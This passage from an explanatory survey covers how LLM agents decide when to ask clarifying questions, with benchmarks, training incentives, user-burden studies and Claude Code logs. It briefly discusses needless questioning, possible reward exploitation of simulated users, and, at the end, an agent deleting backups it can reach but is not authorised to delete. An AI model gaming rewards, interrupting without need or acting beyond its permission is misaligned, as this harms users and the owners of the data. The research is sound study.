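*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model report its confidence in an action separately from its uncertainty about the request. An agent can have high confidence that a command will delete forty files but low confidence that those are the files the worker meant, and a single rating would not distinguish the two. The paper reports better results than earlier approaches on several tests. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a separately trained classifier, instead of the main model, to judge whether a coding request is clear enough. Only unclear requests go to a second model that writes questions.

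*CONTRA* collects many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves, much as van Beek and Cohen proposed for advice in 1991. With a limit of five questions per task, it had the highest F1 of the methods compared on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. F1 penalises both pointless and missed questions.

Another family of methods compares several attempts by the same model. ClarifyGPT, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for code:

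1. The model writes several programs for the same request.
2. The system runs all of them on the same test inputs.
3. If the outputs agree, the system treats the request as clear and returns a program.
4. If they differ, the model looks at the differences and writes a question about them.

If a user asks for a program to organize a list, the model might write three that sort in ascending order and two that sort in descending order. Because their outputs differ, the system asks which order the user wants. If all five sort in ascending order, it doesn't ask, even if the user wanted descending order. Lee and colleagues described the same weakness in methods that compare answers to factual questions. *CONTRA* outscored ClarifyGPT and other methods.

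Comparing interpretations avoids part of the trouble with comparing answers, which can also differ because the model doesn't know the facts. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi have the model write a clarifying question and then several replies that a user might give. The system groups replies with the same meaning and calculates the *entropy* of the groups, which measures how evenly the replies are spread:

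entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of replies in each group. If all ten replies to "What do you mean by old?" refer to the age of the files, the entropy is 0. If eight refer to age and two to the old accounting system, it is about 0.72 bits. An even split gives 1 bit. The system asks the user when the entropy is above a threshold. REVOIR also has the model list possible intents, but then estimates how bad a wrong guess would be, which entropy does not measure.

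Somebody still has to choose the threshold. *Conformal prediction* calculates one from past cases and provides a guarantee about errors. KnowNo, a system that Ren and colleagues described in 2023 in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. For the backup request, with an allowed error rate of 10%, the method would work like this:

1. Developers collect 99 past requests for which they know the right action.
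2. For each request, the model lists possible actions and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The developers write down the score of the right one.
3. They sort these 99 scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For a new request, the agent keeps every action that scores at least 0.15. If exactly one is left, the agent carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

If "delete by age" scores 0.8 and "delete the accounting system's backups" scores 0.2, both stay on the list, so the agent asks. If they score 0.9 and 0.1, only the first stays, so the agent acts on it. In general, with *N* past cases and an allowed error rate of *ε*, the cutoff is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

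The guarantee is that the right action will be among those kept at least 90% of the time. It holds even if the model's scores are poor, because a model that often gives the right action a low score gets a low cutoff, so it keeps more actions and asks more often. But the new requests have to be of the same kind as those used to set the cutoff, so a cutoff set on one company's requests has no guarantee at another.

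The 90% is also an average over all requests, including those where the agent asks. If an agent acts without asking on 20 of every 100 requests, all ten errors that the guarantee allows could fall among those 20, so half of its unaided actions could be wrong. The right action may also be missing from the model's list, which is why KnowNo adds a "none of these" option. Finally, the method counts mistakenly archiving a file and mistakenly deleting one as the same error. REVOIR can treat them differently but has no comparable guarantee.

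### What the tests reward

Researchers build most of these tests by deleting something from a complete request, so they know exactly what is missing and can check whether the agent recovered it. But if every request in a test is incomplete, an agent that always asks will never ask needlessly. Instructions can also encourage agents to ask. *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks, tells agents that the user is "looking for exact answers" and that they can use a tool to ask for missing details. Agents in ordinary use may not get such instructions.

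Some tests, such as *Ambig-SWE*'s detection test and Su and Cardie's, include complete requests, but Wen and colleagues don't report how often their agents stated assumptions about complete questions. An agent that habitually opens its reports with a few assumptions would therefore appear in their table to notice missing information, even if it didn't.

Half the issues in *Ambig-SWE* were incomplete, so needless questions may be more common in practice than its results suggest. If only one request in ten lacked a detail the agent needed, then at the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement would ask about nine of the ten incomplete requests in every hundred, but also about 22 of the 90 complete ones. About 70% of its interruptions would be unnecessary. For Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement, about a quarter would be.

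*Ambig-SWE* may also score careful agents unfairly on detection. It counts only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that studies the code for longer before asking is scored as having missed the gap. According to the blog post, more than half of Claude's questions in Edwards and Schuster's split system came after the early stage of the task.

On the other hand, the summaries are probably easier to recognise as incomplete than the incomplete requests people write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that annotators had marked as underspecified. The real issues contained more code, error messages and links, and so looked more complete. The researchers couldn't use these issues in the test because nobody had recorded what information was missing. NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test of agents with tools, modelled its unclear instructions on mistakes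 in real ones. Some of these instructions couldn't be carried out with any available tool, so asking the user a question doesn't help with them.

Tests that delete details from requests also leave out requests that have two meanings. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested both kinds. Among the failures that a complete request could have prevented, agents asked a question in 37.0% of cases where the goal was missing and 12.7% of cases where it was stated but ambiguous. The human builders in the Minecraft study had the same tendency.

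## Why training makes models guess, and how they are taught to ask

In the software tests, Qwen 3 Coder could ask informative questions but did so only when it had to. Some researchers trace this to how developers train models.

### The argument from incentives

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further in two ways. In *preference training*, people or another model compare replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the kind of reply that wins. In *reinforcement learning* on tasks, the model attempts something like a programming problem, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the developer makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The argument that this produces guessing has four premises:

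1. Raters judge single replies, without seeing how the conversation would continue.
2. Seen alone, an answer looks more useful than a question.
3. Preference training amplifies that difference.
4. The tasks used for reinforcement learning are already complete, so asking earns nothing.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write in *Found in Conversation* that standard training rewards models for their immediate next turn, which reinforces a habit of answering too soon. They take this point from work on CollabLLM, a training method described below. The claim describes common practice, and outsiders can rarely check it for a particular assistant because companies keep most of their preference data private.

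Raters might favour answers over clarifying questions. Someone comparing replies to "Book a flight to Portland" sees a finished itinerary next to "Oregon or Maine?" A rater who didn't write the request isn't affected by a wrong guess and may not even notice it. This explanation is an inference rather than a measured result, and a company could instruct its raters to mark down answers that ignore an obvious ambiguity. A 2024 study by Shaikh and other researchers reported that training on the preference data then in use reduced grounding. This supports the argument's conclusion but doesn't show what the raters had disliked.

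The amplification follows from the mathematics of a standard form of preference training, which looks for a model that pleases the raters without straying too far from the original one. If the only choice is between a question and an answer, the best solution is

new odds of asking = old odds × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^(1/*β*)

Here *q* is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the question, and *β* sets the penalty for straying from the original model. Suppose the original model asks half the time and raters prefer the question in 40% of comparisons. The trained model would ask less than 2% of the time with *β* at 0.1, and about 31% of the time with *β* at 0.5. Real training stops short of the best solution, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. The formula treats both preferences alike, so if raters preferred the question in 60% of comparisons, the model with *β* at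 0.1 would ask 98% of the time.

When software tests score a model in reinforcement learning, nobody is there to answer its questions. A model that stops to ask scores zero, while one with a 30% chance of guessing right averages 0.3. Guessing therefore scores higher even when a detail is missing, unless the developer adds someone who can answer. Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers do this. Qwen 3 Coder's lack of questions fits this explanation, and so does Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' finding that a model asked less often at higher reasoning effort. Neither result rules out other causes, such as too few clarifying questions in the text the models first learned from.

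### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Early guessing measurably harms performance, whatever its cause. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, operating software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. One maths problem became a conversation that opened with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages added that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes, and that he wants 60.

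In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation, so a model that asked about melting would probably get the detail about melting next. Nobody told the models that more details would follow. For comparison, the same models received each original instruction whole and, in a separate test, all its pieces as a bulleted list in one message. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations.

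With the bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. When the pieces arrived one at a time, performance was 39% lower on average, and every model did worse on every task. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations. A model could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best one, as Laban and colleagues explain in the version published in 2026.

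Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model. The score near the top of the range fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail at it in the next, given the same information.

To see whether early commitment was the cause, the researchers grouped the coding and maths conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. Conversations with a first attempt in the first fifth averaged 30.9 points, and the average rose with each later group, to 64.4 for the last fifth. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not control when the models answered, and the problems that drew early guesses may have been harder. The pattern also has exceptions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 66.4 when its first attempt came in the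 fourth fifth and 50.2 when it came in the last.

Another of their tests comes closer to showing a cause. After an ordinary piece-by-piece conversation, the simulated user repeated every detail in one last message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the same model scored 90.9 when it received the list of details with no conversation before it. It had all the information both times, so something about the earlier conversation lowered its score. The likely cause is the model's own wrong answers, which it tends to build on, though the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the conversation's length.

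Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem, because their simulated users always supplied every detail in the end and never gave up. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points to a bias in the other direction, because these users didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. A person who saw the model assume that no snowballs melt would probably correct it. The one-piece rule also limits what the experiment shows about asking, since even a model that replied "Please tell me everything first" would have received only one detail.

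### Newer models

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models released since GPT-5. The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The article is a second-hand summary and predates the models of late 2026.

A separate team, Chen and colleagues, reproduced the effect with losses of at least 31% on the maths task, but they used five small open-weight models from 2024. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested newer models on conversations in which later requests depended on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, a much smaller loss. However, this test didn't repeat Laban's experiment, because each message made a new request instead of supplying a missing piece of an old one. The scoring method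 may also have caused part of the decline, since the judge couldn't see results the model obtained earlier with its tools. The 33% figure therefore remains the closest thing to a current estimate.

### Teaching a model to wait

Chen and colleagues train a model not to answer too early. They split complete maths problems into pieces, as Laban and colleagues did, and write a suitable reply for each stage. When little is known, the reply holds off on answering. Later it asks for a particular missing fact, and another model checks that the fact is both missing and necessary. They then train the model to imitate these replies.

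Imitation taught the models to wait, but afterwards they tended to wait too long. A second stage therefore trains each model to match a copy of itself. The copy receives all the pieces of a problem in a single message, where it does well, while the model being trained goes through the conversation and gives its own replies along the way. Training brings the model's probabilities for each word of the final answer closer to the copy's. On the maths task, the finished models reached 92 to 100% of the single-message score.

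This is strong evidence that the models already had the skill they needed. But the training teaches them to wait for information more than to ask for it, because the user in these conversations always goes on to supply the missing facts. The office worker who asks the assistant to get rid of the old backups doesn't know anything is missing, and will say nothing more unless the assistant asks.

### Judging a question by what follows

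Other methods change how the training values a question. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) is an early one. In outline, as M R and colleagues describe it, the method picks out conversations according to how likely they make an ideal response:

1. The model questions a simulated user about a request, in several separate conversations.
2. An "oracle", which has the information that the model lacks, writes the ideal response.
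3. The system calculates how probable the model finds that response after each conversation.
4. Developers train the model on the conversations that made it most probable.

If the user wants a dinner recipe and can't eat nuts, the oracle writes a recipe without them. Asking about allergies makes that recipe more probable, but asking how many plates the user owns doesn't. A question can be judged by this effect, without anyone having to find it appealing in itself.

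In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) still train on preference comparisons, but they judge each clarifying question only after simulating the turns that follow it. For an ambiguous question, they simulate several users, each with a different interpretation. Each user answers the candidate clarifying questions, and the model then answers the original question. The preferred clarifying question is the one whose answers best help the model work out what each user meant. For the question about when the US left the gold standard, "At home or internationally?" would separate a user who means 1933 from one who means 1971. A rater might find "Are you interested in economic history?" friendlier, but it would be rejected because both users could say yes.

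*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to longer conversations. It simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply, then rewards the reply based on task success, efficiency and user engagement across those continuations. A confident first draft that the user has to correct four times can therefore score lower than a question followed by one good draft. The researchers also tested their model with real users on writing tasks.

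All three methods address the first two premises of the argument, because they reward a question for the answer it makes possible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise such training for typically assuming that a question burdens every user equally. Their complaint that earlier work left no room for user corrections also applies to STaR-GATE and the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi.

### Recovering the details of a picture

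M R and colleagues published a more fully tested method in October 2026. They chose image generation because people routinely leave details out of their requests, and because a complete specification is available in the form of a very detailed description of a photograph. They prepared 479 such descriptions as follows:

1. A language model breaks the description into 20 to 45 separate details, each with a yes-or-no check.
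2. The system hides between 1 and 15 of them, choosing important details more often.
3. A language model rewrites the rest as a short request.

In one case, the request mentions a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole. The hidden details include the black horse and buggy on the sign, the direction they face and the blue sky behind. The corresponding checks are questions such as "Is the caution sign weathered?"

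The assistant, Qwen3-8B, sees only the request. It questions a simulated user who has the full description but must answer only what the assistant asks. It then writes its own description, and another model applies the checks for the hidden details. The reward is simply

hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details

During training, the assistant has 32 conversations about each request. If it recovers half the details on average but three-quarters in one conversation, training makes everything it wrote in that conversation more likely. Training also makes what it wrote in below-average conversations less likely. A detail that the assistant can guess from the request alone raises the whole group's average, so recovering it does little to lift any one conversation above that average.

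The researchers trained two versions, one with a patient user who answered one question for each hidden detail, and the other with a user who might stop at any point. The chance that this second user stops after *b* questions or fewer is (*b*/*B*)^1.5, where *B* is the largest number of questions allowed. With eight questions allowed, for example, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fourth.

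The table shows the percentage of hidden details the assistant recovered on 78 new requests. In the middle two columns, the assistant had to keep asking until it had asked as many questions as there were hidden details or the user stopped. In the last column, it could also stop on its own. The two approximate figures come from subtracting the reported gains.

| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user | Impatient user, assistant may stop |
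|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 | about 28 | about 13 |
| Trained with patient user | 13.6 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
| Trained with impatient user | 18.2 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 57.7 |

With a patient user, training added 50.6 percentage points for the first version (95% confidence interval 43.8 to 57.3) and 48.7 for the second (42.4 to 55.0). When the assistants couldn't ask questions, the trained versions did about as well as the untrained one, so training had improved their questions rather than their guesses.

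Incentives alone don't explain the untrained model's results. It rarely asked questions unprompted, but making it ask added only about 13 points to what it could recover by guessing, so it lacked skill as well as the tendency to ask. Instructing it to ask more often would not have solved the problem.

### The experiment with people

The researchers then compared the untrained assistant with the one trained on patient users in a preregistered study, meaning they had recorded their plan in advance. The results cover 76 people and 456 sessions. The researchers slightly relaxed one planned time limit, which affected three participants. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop whenever they liked. At the end, an image generator produced one picture. Each person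 did three sessions with each assistant, in random order, and expected a bonus for close matches.

As in the software tests, the researchers converted texts, and here also pictures, into lists of numbers to compare them. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and recorded how much the questions improved on the participant's first prompt.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
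|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words of dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained assistant, people answered 2.27 fewer questions after adjusting for differences between photographs (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.82). They also finished sooner and got about twice the improvement.

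For sessions on the same photograph with the same number of questions, the trained assistant's estimated advantage was 0.0337 for the description (0.0159 to 0.0515) and 0.0141 for the picture (0.0045 to 0.0237). These estimates are about double the unadjusted differences in the table, because people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions. The unadjusted differences are closer to what a user would experience. They are small on this scale, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants were more satisfied with the pictures.

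The trained assistant needed fewer questions partly because each one asked for more. Its questions were about 21 words longer on average, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more that began "What specific details should be included". These let people give several details at once, which suits someone describing a photograph. They would suit the office worker less, since a cutoff date is easier to confirm than to describe.

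Both assistants had instructions to ask a question every time until the participant stopped them. The study therefore shows that training improved the questions, but not that the trained assistant can tell when to ask.

### Are simulated users too easy?

Simulated users answer immediately, stay consistent and are never short of time, so a model trained with them could learn habits that real people won't tolerate. In the human study, participants answered a median of three questions per session, although the assistant was ready to ask 15.

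Simulating impatience, the obvious remedy, didn't help here. Even with impatient users, the version that had practised with them recovered slightly less than the version that hadn't. One possible reason is that the simulated user's patience was a random number fixed before the conversation began, so the quality of the assistant's questions couldn't affect it. Real people stopped earlier with the better assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they felt they had communicated enough, and propose building this into future simulations.

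Still, the gains carried over from simulated users to people, which is the best available reply to the objection. Dai and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real users supports the same conclusion. In both studies, though, the people had a definite target. M R and colleagues' participants could look at the photograph throughout, and the researchers acknowledge that real users' preferences may be uncertain or change. A model trained on simulated users with complete descriptions may press undecided users for specifics they can't yet give.

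### Does training produce needless questions?

If developers reward asking, a model may learn to ask even when it doesn't need to. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem after the first stage of training, when their models waited too long. In the kitchen test, the model fine-tuned to ask asked far more questions than REVOIR and got worse results.

One reply is to reward the result rather than the question, as M R and colleagues do. An empty question then earns nothing and uses up a turn that could have recovered a detail. They also checked whether the assistant was exploiting the simulated user with questions so broad that the user gave everything away. In an audit of 667 answers, 31% contained two or more hidden details, but the user volunteered only 1% of the details without being asked about them or their topic.

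When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions. When they could ask up to two questions per hidden detail, they asked 0.5 to 4.8 fewer on average than when they had to ask one per detail, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details. So the reward didn't produce endless questioning. But every request in the experiment was missing at least one detail, and the assistants had no practice in deciding when to stop because training always set the number of questions.

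A developer could discourage needless questions by subtracting a small penalty, say 0.05, from the reward every time the model asks a question. With eight hidden details, recovering one adds 0.125 to the reward. A question with a 30% chance of recovering a detail would then add 0.0375 on average but lose 0.05, so the model would learn not to ask it. CollabLLM's efficiency term serves a similar purpose. The right penalty is hard to choose because questions bother some users more than others. REVOIR takes the penalty as a setting each time it runs, so it doesn't have to be fixed during training.

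Developers would also have to include complete requests in training. If each question carries a penalty, asking about a complete request can only lower the model's score, so training would favor distinguishing complete requests from incomplete ones.

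## What questions cost users, in experiments and in daily use

How much a question burdens a user depends on what the assistant asks, how it words the question and what the user is doing when it arrives. A fixed training penalty is the same for every question.

### Where the cost comes from

Suppose an organiser has handed an agent the invitations for a conference dinner, and the agent stops to ask whether speakers may bring partners.

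The organiser has to read the question, which takes longer if the agent puts three paragraphs of progress report in front of it, and then work out an answer. This takes no time if they already know, but if the answer depends on the budget, a question that takes five seconds to read may take a day to answer.

The task also has to wait for the answer. If the agent asks at 10:05 and the organiser sees the question at 11:30, the invitations are delayed by 85 minutes, even though answering takes only a few seconds. The agent can shorten the delay by doing whatever doesn't depend on the answer, such as collecting addresses.

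The organiser also can't fully stop thinking about the job, which was a benefit of handing it over. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work to catch wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But watching mostly felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, but their attention was broken up because the agent might finish, get stuck or need them at any moment. This happens even when the agent never asks anything. An agent could reduce the interruption by telling the user at the start whether it expects to need them.

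Users also can't easily answer some questions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A lawyer who wants a script to flag missing clauses in contracts can say which clauses matter, but may struggle to answer if the agent asks which programming library to use. Users mostly leave that kind of decision to the agent.

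### The form of the question

An open question, such as "Who should I invite?", is quick to read, but the user has to compose the answer. That answer can include things the assistant hasn't thought of and settle several points at once. In the 76-person picture experiment, people finished sooner with the assistant whose questions were longer and more open.

A multiple-choice question saves the user some writing but adds reading. If the options are "speakers only", "speakers and partners" and "everyone registered", the organiser can choose quickly and may notice an option they hadn't considered. But someone who wants speakers and sponsors has to notice that this option is missing and needs a way to say so. A person in a hurry may pick the closest option instead.

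Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to answer but usually give the agent the least information. Choosing among eight equally likely guest lists for a dinner takes three yes-or-no questions, even if the agent picks the questions perfectly. They work best when the agent already has a good guess. If it is 80% sure that the dinner is for speakers only, asking "Speakers only?" has an 80% chance of settling the guest list.

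### Before the task or during it

At the start of a task, the user still has the request in mind, and the agent hasn't built anything on a wrong guess. But the agent hasn't looked at the files either, so it may ask about things it could find there or about problems that never come up.

Later questions can be more specific. Halfway through, the agent might ask, "The restaurant seats 60, and with partners there would be 74. Should I look for a bigger one?" It couldn't have asked this at the start. But by then the organiser may have moved on to something else, and has to remember where things stood before answering. A sensible compromise is for the agent to look around briefly, then ask every question it can foresee in one message before the long part of the work.

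On short jobs, it hardly matters when the agent asks a question, because the user is probably still at the screen. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code (the agent's work between the user's message and its next stop) lasted about 45 seconds. About one turn in a thousand lasted more than 40 minutes, and the user could easily be away when the agent asks a question near the end of such a turn.

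Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar, a side panel designed to raise doubts without stopping the work. It lists decisions the agent has made on its own and suggests directions to explore, but it can't change the work itself. Sixteen people built a web application or made a video with and without the panel. With it, they spent less time switching away, felt less distracted, and noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product.

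But they also reported a higher mental workload. Some of this was thinking about the task, which they welcomed, and some was interpreting the suggestions, especially those that were too many steps ahead. Even an optional question takes effort to read and understand.

### Search users and poor questions

Much of the experimental evidence on how questions burden users comes from search. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an online experiment in which a system asked people questions to find a target product in a catalogue. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. Most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant.

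These people were far more patient than the participants in the picture experiment, who answered a median of three questions. This may be because a shopper can tell when the right product has appeared, whereas a description of a picture can always include more detail.

Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the target product. If each answer independently has a 12% chance of being wrong, someone who answers 11 questions gets them all right only about a quarter of the time (0.88¹¹ ≈ 0.25). A system that rules out every product that conflicts with an answer would then usually rule out the right one. Tests with simulated users who always answer correctly would not reveal this problem.

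Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, found that high-quality questions improved people's performance and satisfaction, but low- and mid-quality ones did harm. They concluded that when only weaker questions are available, it may be better to let people search without any. The result for mid-quality questions matters more for designers because it means that being roughly on topic isn't enough. The harm could be greater with an agent that stops and waits for an answer, since a search user can often ignore a question and read the results.

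The study also found that people's need for questions varied with how good the search results were and how hard the task seemed. Someone who already has a good result on the screen gains little from being asked what they meant.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether a question helped. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) used logs from a search engine that displayed questions with clickable answers. Clicks were a poor measure of satisfaction, because users could also get what they needed from an answer box or the list of results. The researchers therefore looked for signs of dissatisfaction and left a full study of satisfaction for later. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) counts a question as useful if it leads to higher satisfaction, so a pleasant question could count as useful even if it changed nothing else.

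### Friction in Claude.ai conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. They found *friction*, which they defined as anything that slowed the user's progress towards their goal, in 49.7% of the conversations.

In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the friction came from both a vague request and the model's misreading of it. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted. The user alone caused it in 19.4%, nearly always by making a vague request. Vague requests therefore contributed to about 61% of the friction, or roughly 30% of all conversations. A clarifying question might have helped in some of these, though some users would have had no answer ready.

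When conversations had friction, most users tried to fix the problem. In about half of these conversations, they repaired it directly, for example by correcting the model or pasting in missing text. In 22.3%, they reworded the request. Shao and colleagues report productive outcomes in 61.8% of cases with repair and 67.1% of those with *disambiguation*.

In the second figure, disambiguation means that the user checked for a misunderstanding, for instance by asking the assistant a question, so the figure is not a success rate for the assistant's questions. The labelling also makes disambiguation look more successful, because friction counts as productive if it leads to clarification. Users who know what to ask may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

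People put in more effort when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial, private tasks and 12.4 for tasks with serious or irreversible consequences. Requests also became more precise. This suggests that users might also accept more questions about important work, although the study didn't test that.

A language model assigned all the labels behind these figures. The researchers developed the instructions for each label by comparing Claude Haiku 4.5's labels with their own on ten public conversations. Agreement started at 56%, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100%. Because they tuned the instructions on those ten conversations, the perfect agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

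The researchers also never saw the Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic drew the sample, removed the fewer than 5% that broke its usage policies, ran its own analysis tool and gave the researchers the totals. The team describes its conclusions as independent of the company, but outsiders can't check the labels against the chats. The sample covers only consumer chat with one company's models and excludes Claude Code and Cowork.

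Friction is also a poor measure of whether an assistant asks too little. The instructions for identifying it included "clarification loops", so the count could include useful questions and would miss wrong guesses that users didn't notice.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

In its autonomy study, Anthropic examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more often as goals became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic plots these rates but does not state the values in its text. In a blog post about the study, the software company Cosmic puts them at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions on the most complex goals. These figures are second-hand but fit the pattern Anthropic describes.

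Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% about vague requests clearly concern what the user meant. A choice between approaches may reveal the user's priorities, such as speed over low cost, or may be purely technical. If the mix is the same on the most complex goals, about 2% of turns on those goals ended with a question about a vague request (13% of 16.4%), or about 8% if every choice between approaches is included.

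People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A good question would presumably have drawn out some of the missing context, but an agent has no reason to ask about a mistake it hasn't detected. Interruptions rose with experience, from about 5% of turns for new users to 9% for experienced ones, probably because experienced users let the agent run and step in when needed. A low interruption rate therefore doesn't show that an agent guesses users' intent well.

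Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. A simple count of questions can be misleading, as one small case shows. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes sessions in which people used agents to speed up low-level code. In those sessions, Claude Code asked the user 35 structured questions, but 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop, so they were at least partly offers to finish.

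### A second set of logs

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code, the source of about 69% of the data, stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupted it more often than it asked, in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns. They also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

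Baumann and colleagues note that their rate of questions is much lower than Anthropic's. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic's 16.4% covers only the most complex goals, while their 3% covers all goals. If Anthropic's rate more than doubled between the simplest goals and the most complex, it was below 8.2% on the simplest. The studies may also have counted different kinds of stops as requests for clarification.

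The two studies also covered different users and periods. Programmers who publish their logs are early adopters, and their median turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half of Anthropic's figure. Their sessions also come mostly from later in 2026, when people were using newer models. Neither study can show how much each difference matters.

### Why logs and benchmarks seem to disagree

In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the incomplete requests under neutral instructions. This figure and the 3% have different denominators, so the gap between them doesn't show that the agent had almost stopped asking.

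The benchmark's 56% is measured per task, while the 3% in the logs is measured per turn. *SWE-chat* has about 229,000 prompts, or nearly 13 per session, so 3% per turn is about two questions for every five sessions. The 56% also covers only incomplete requests. Many real prompts need no clarification, such as "commit this" or "what does this function do?", and the earlier conversation often supplies what other prompts leave out.

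Claude Code also has its own instructions and settings, and its users can stop it when they see it going wrong. In a test where nobody is watching, the agent can get the missing detail only by asking. An agent that asks less often in Claude Code than in such a test may be responding sensibly to this difference.

The biggest obstacle is that logs don't record the questions an agent should have asked. *ClarEval* can measure how many turns an agent takes to recover a missing premise because its designers know what is missing. A log with three questions in 100 turns looks the same whether the agent asked exactly the right questions or missed most of them. If only three requests lacked something important and the agent asked about each, its record was perfect. If ten did, it missed at least seven, or all ten if its questions were about something else.

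User corrections fill only part of this gap. The 46% in *SWE-chat* includes reports of faulty code that no clarifying question would have prevented. Some users also change their minds, so a later correction doesn't prove that the first guess was wrong. And users don't correct wrong guesses that they fail to notice.

Benchmarks have the opposite weakness. They record which detail was missing, but they can't measure how much a question interrupts someone, because their users are simulated. An experiment in a working product could measure both. Each time the agent wrote a question, the developer would show it to a random half of users and have the agent proceed on its best guess for the rest. Comparing the two groups' finished work and the time they spent on it would show whether the questions were worth asking. The test would have to exclude actions that can't be undone.

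## Acting on a guess with tools: reversibility and permission

A researcher testing clarifying questions can leave out irreversible actions, but an agent in use sometimes has to decide whether to take one. It has to determine what the user wants, whether the action would help achieve it, and whether the user has authorised it. Even if the agent infers the goal correctly, it may not have permission to take the action.

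Suppose the agent has correctly inferred that the office worker wants to free space on the shared drive. Deleting the five largest backups would help, but they belong to accounting. The worker didn't mention accounting's files and probably has no right to delete them. The agent's account may be able to delete them, but that doesn't mean the agent has permission to.

A user can also authorise something they don't want. A worker who says "Delete any of my backups you like" has given permission to delete last week's backup, but almost certainly wants to keep it.

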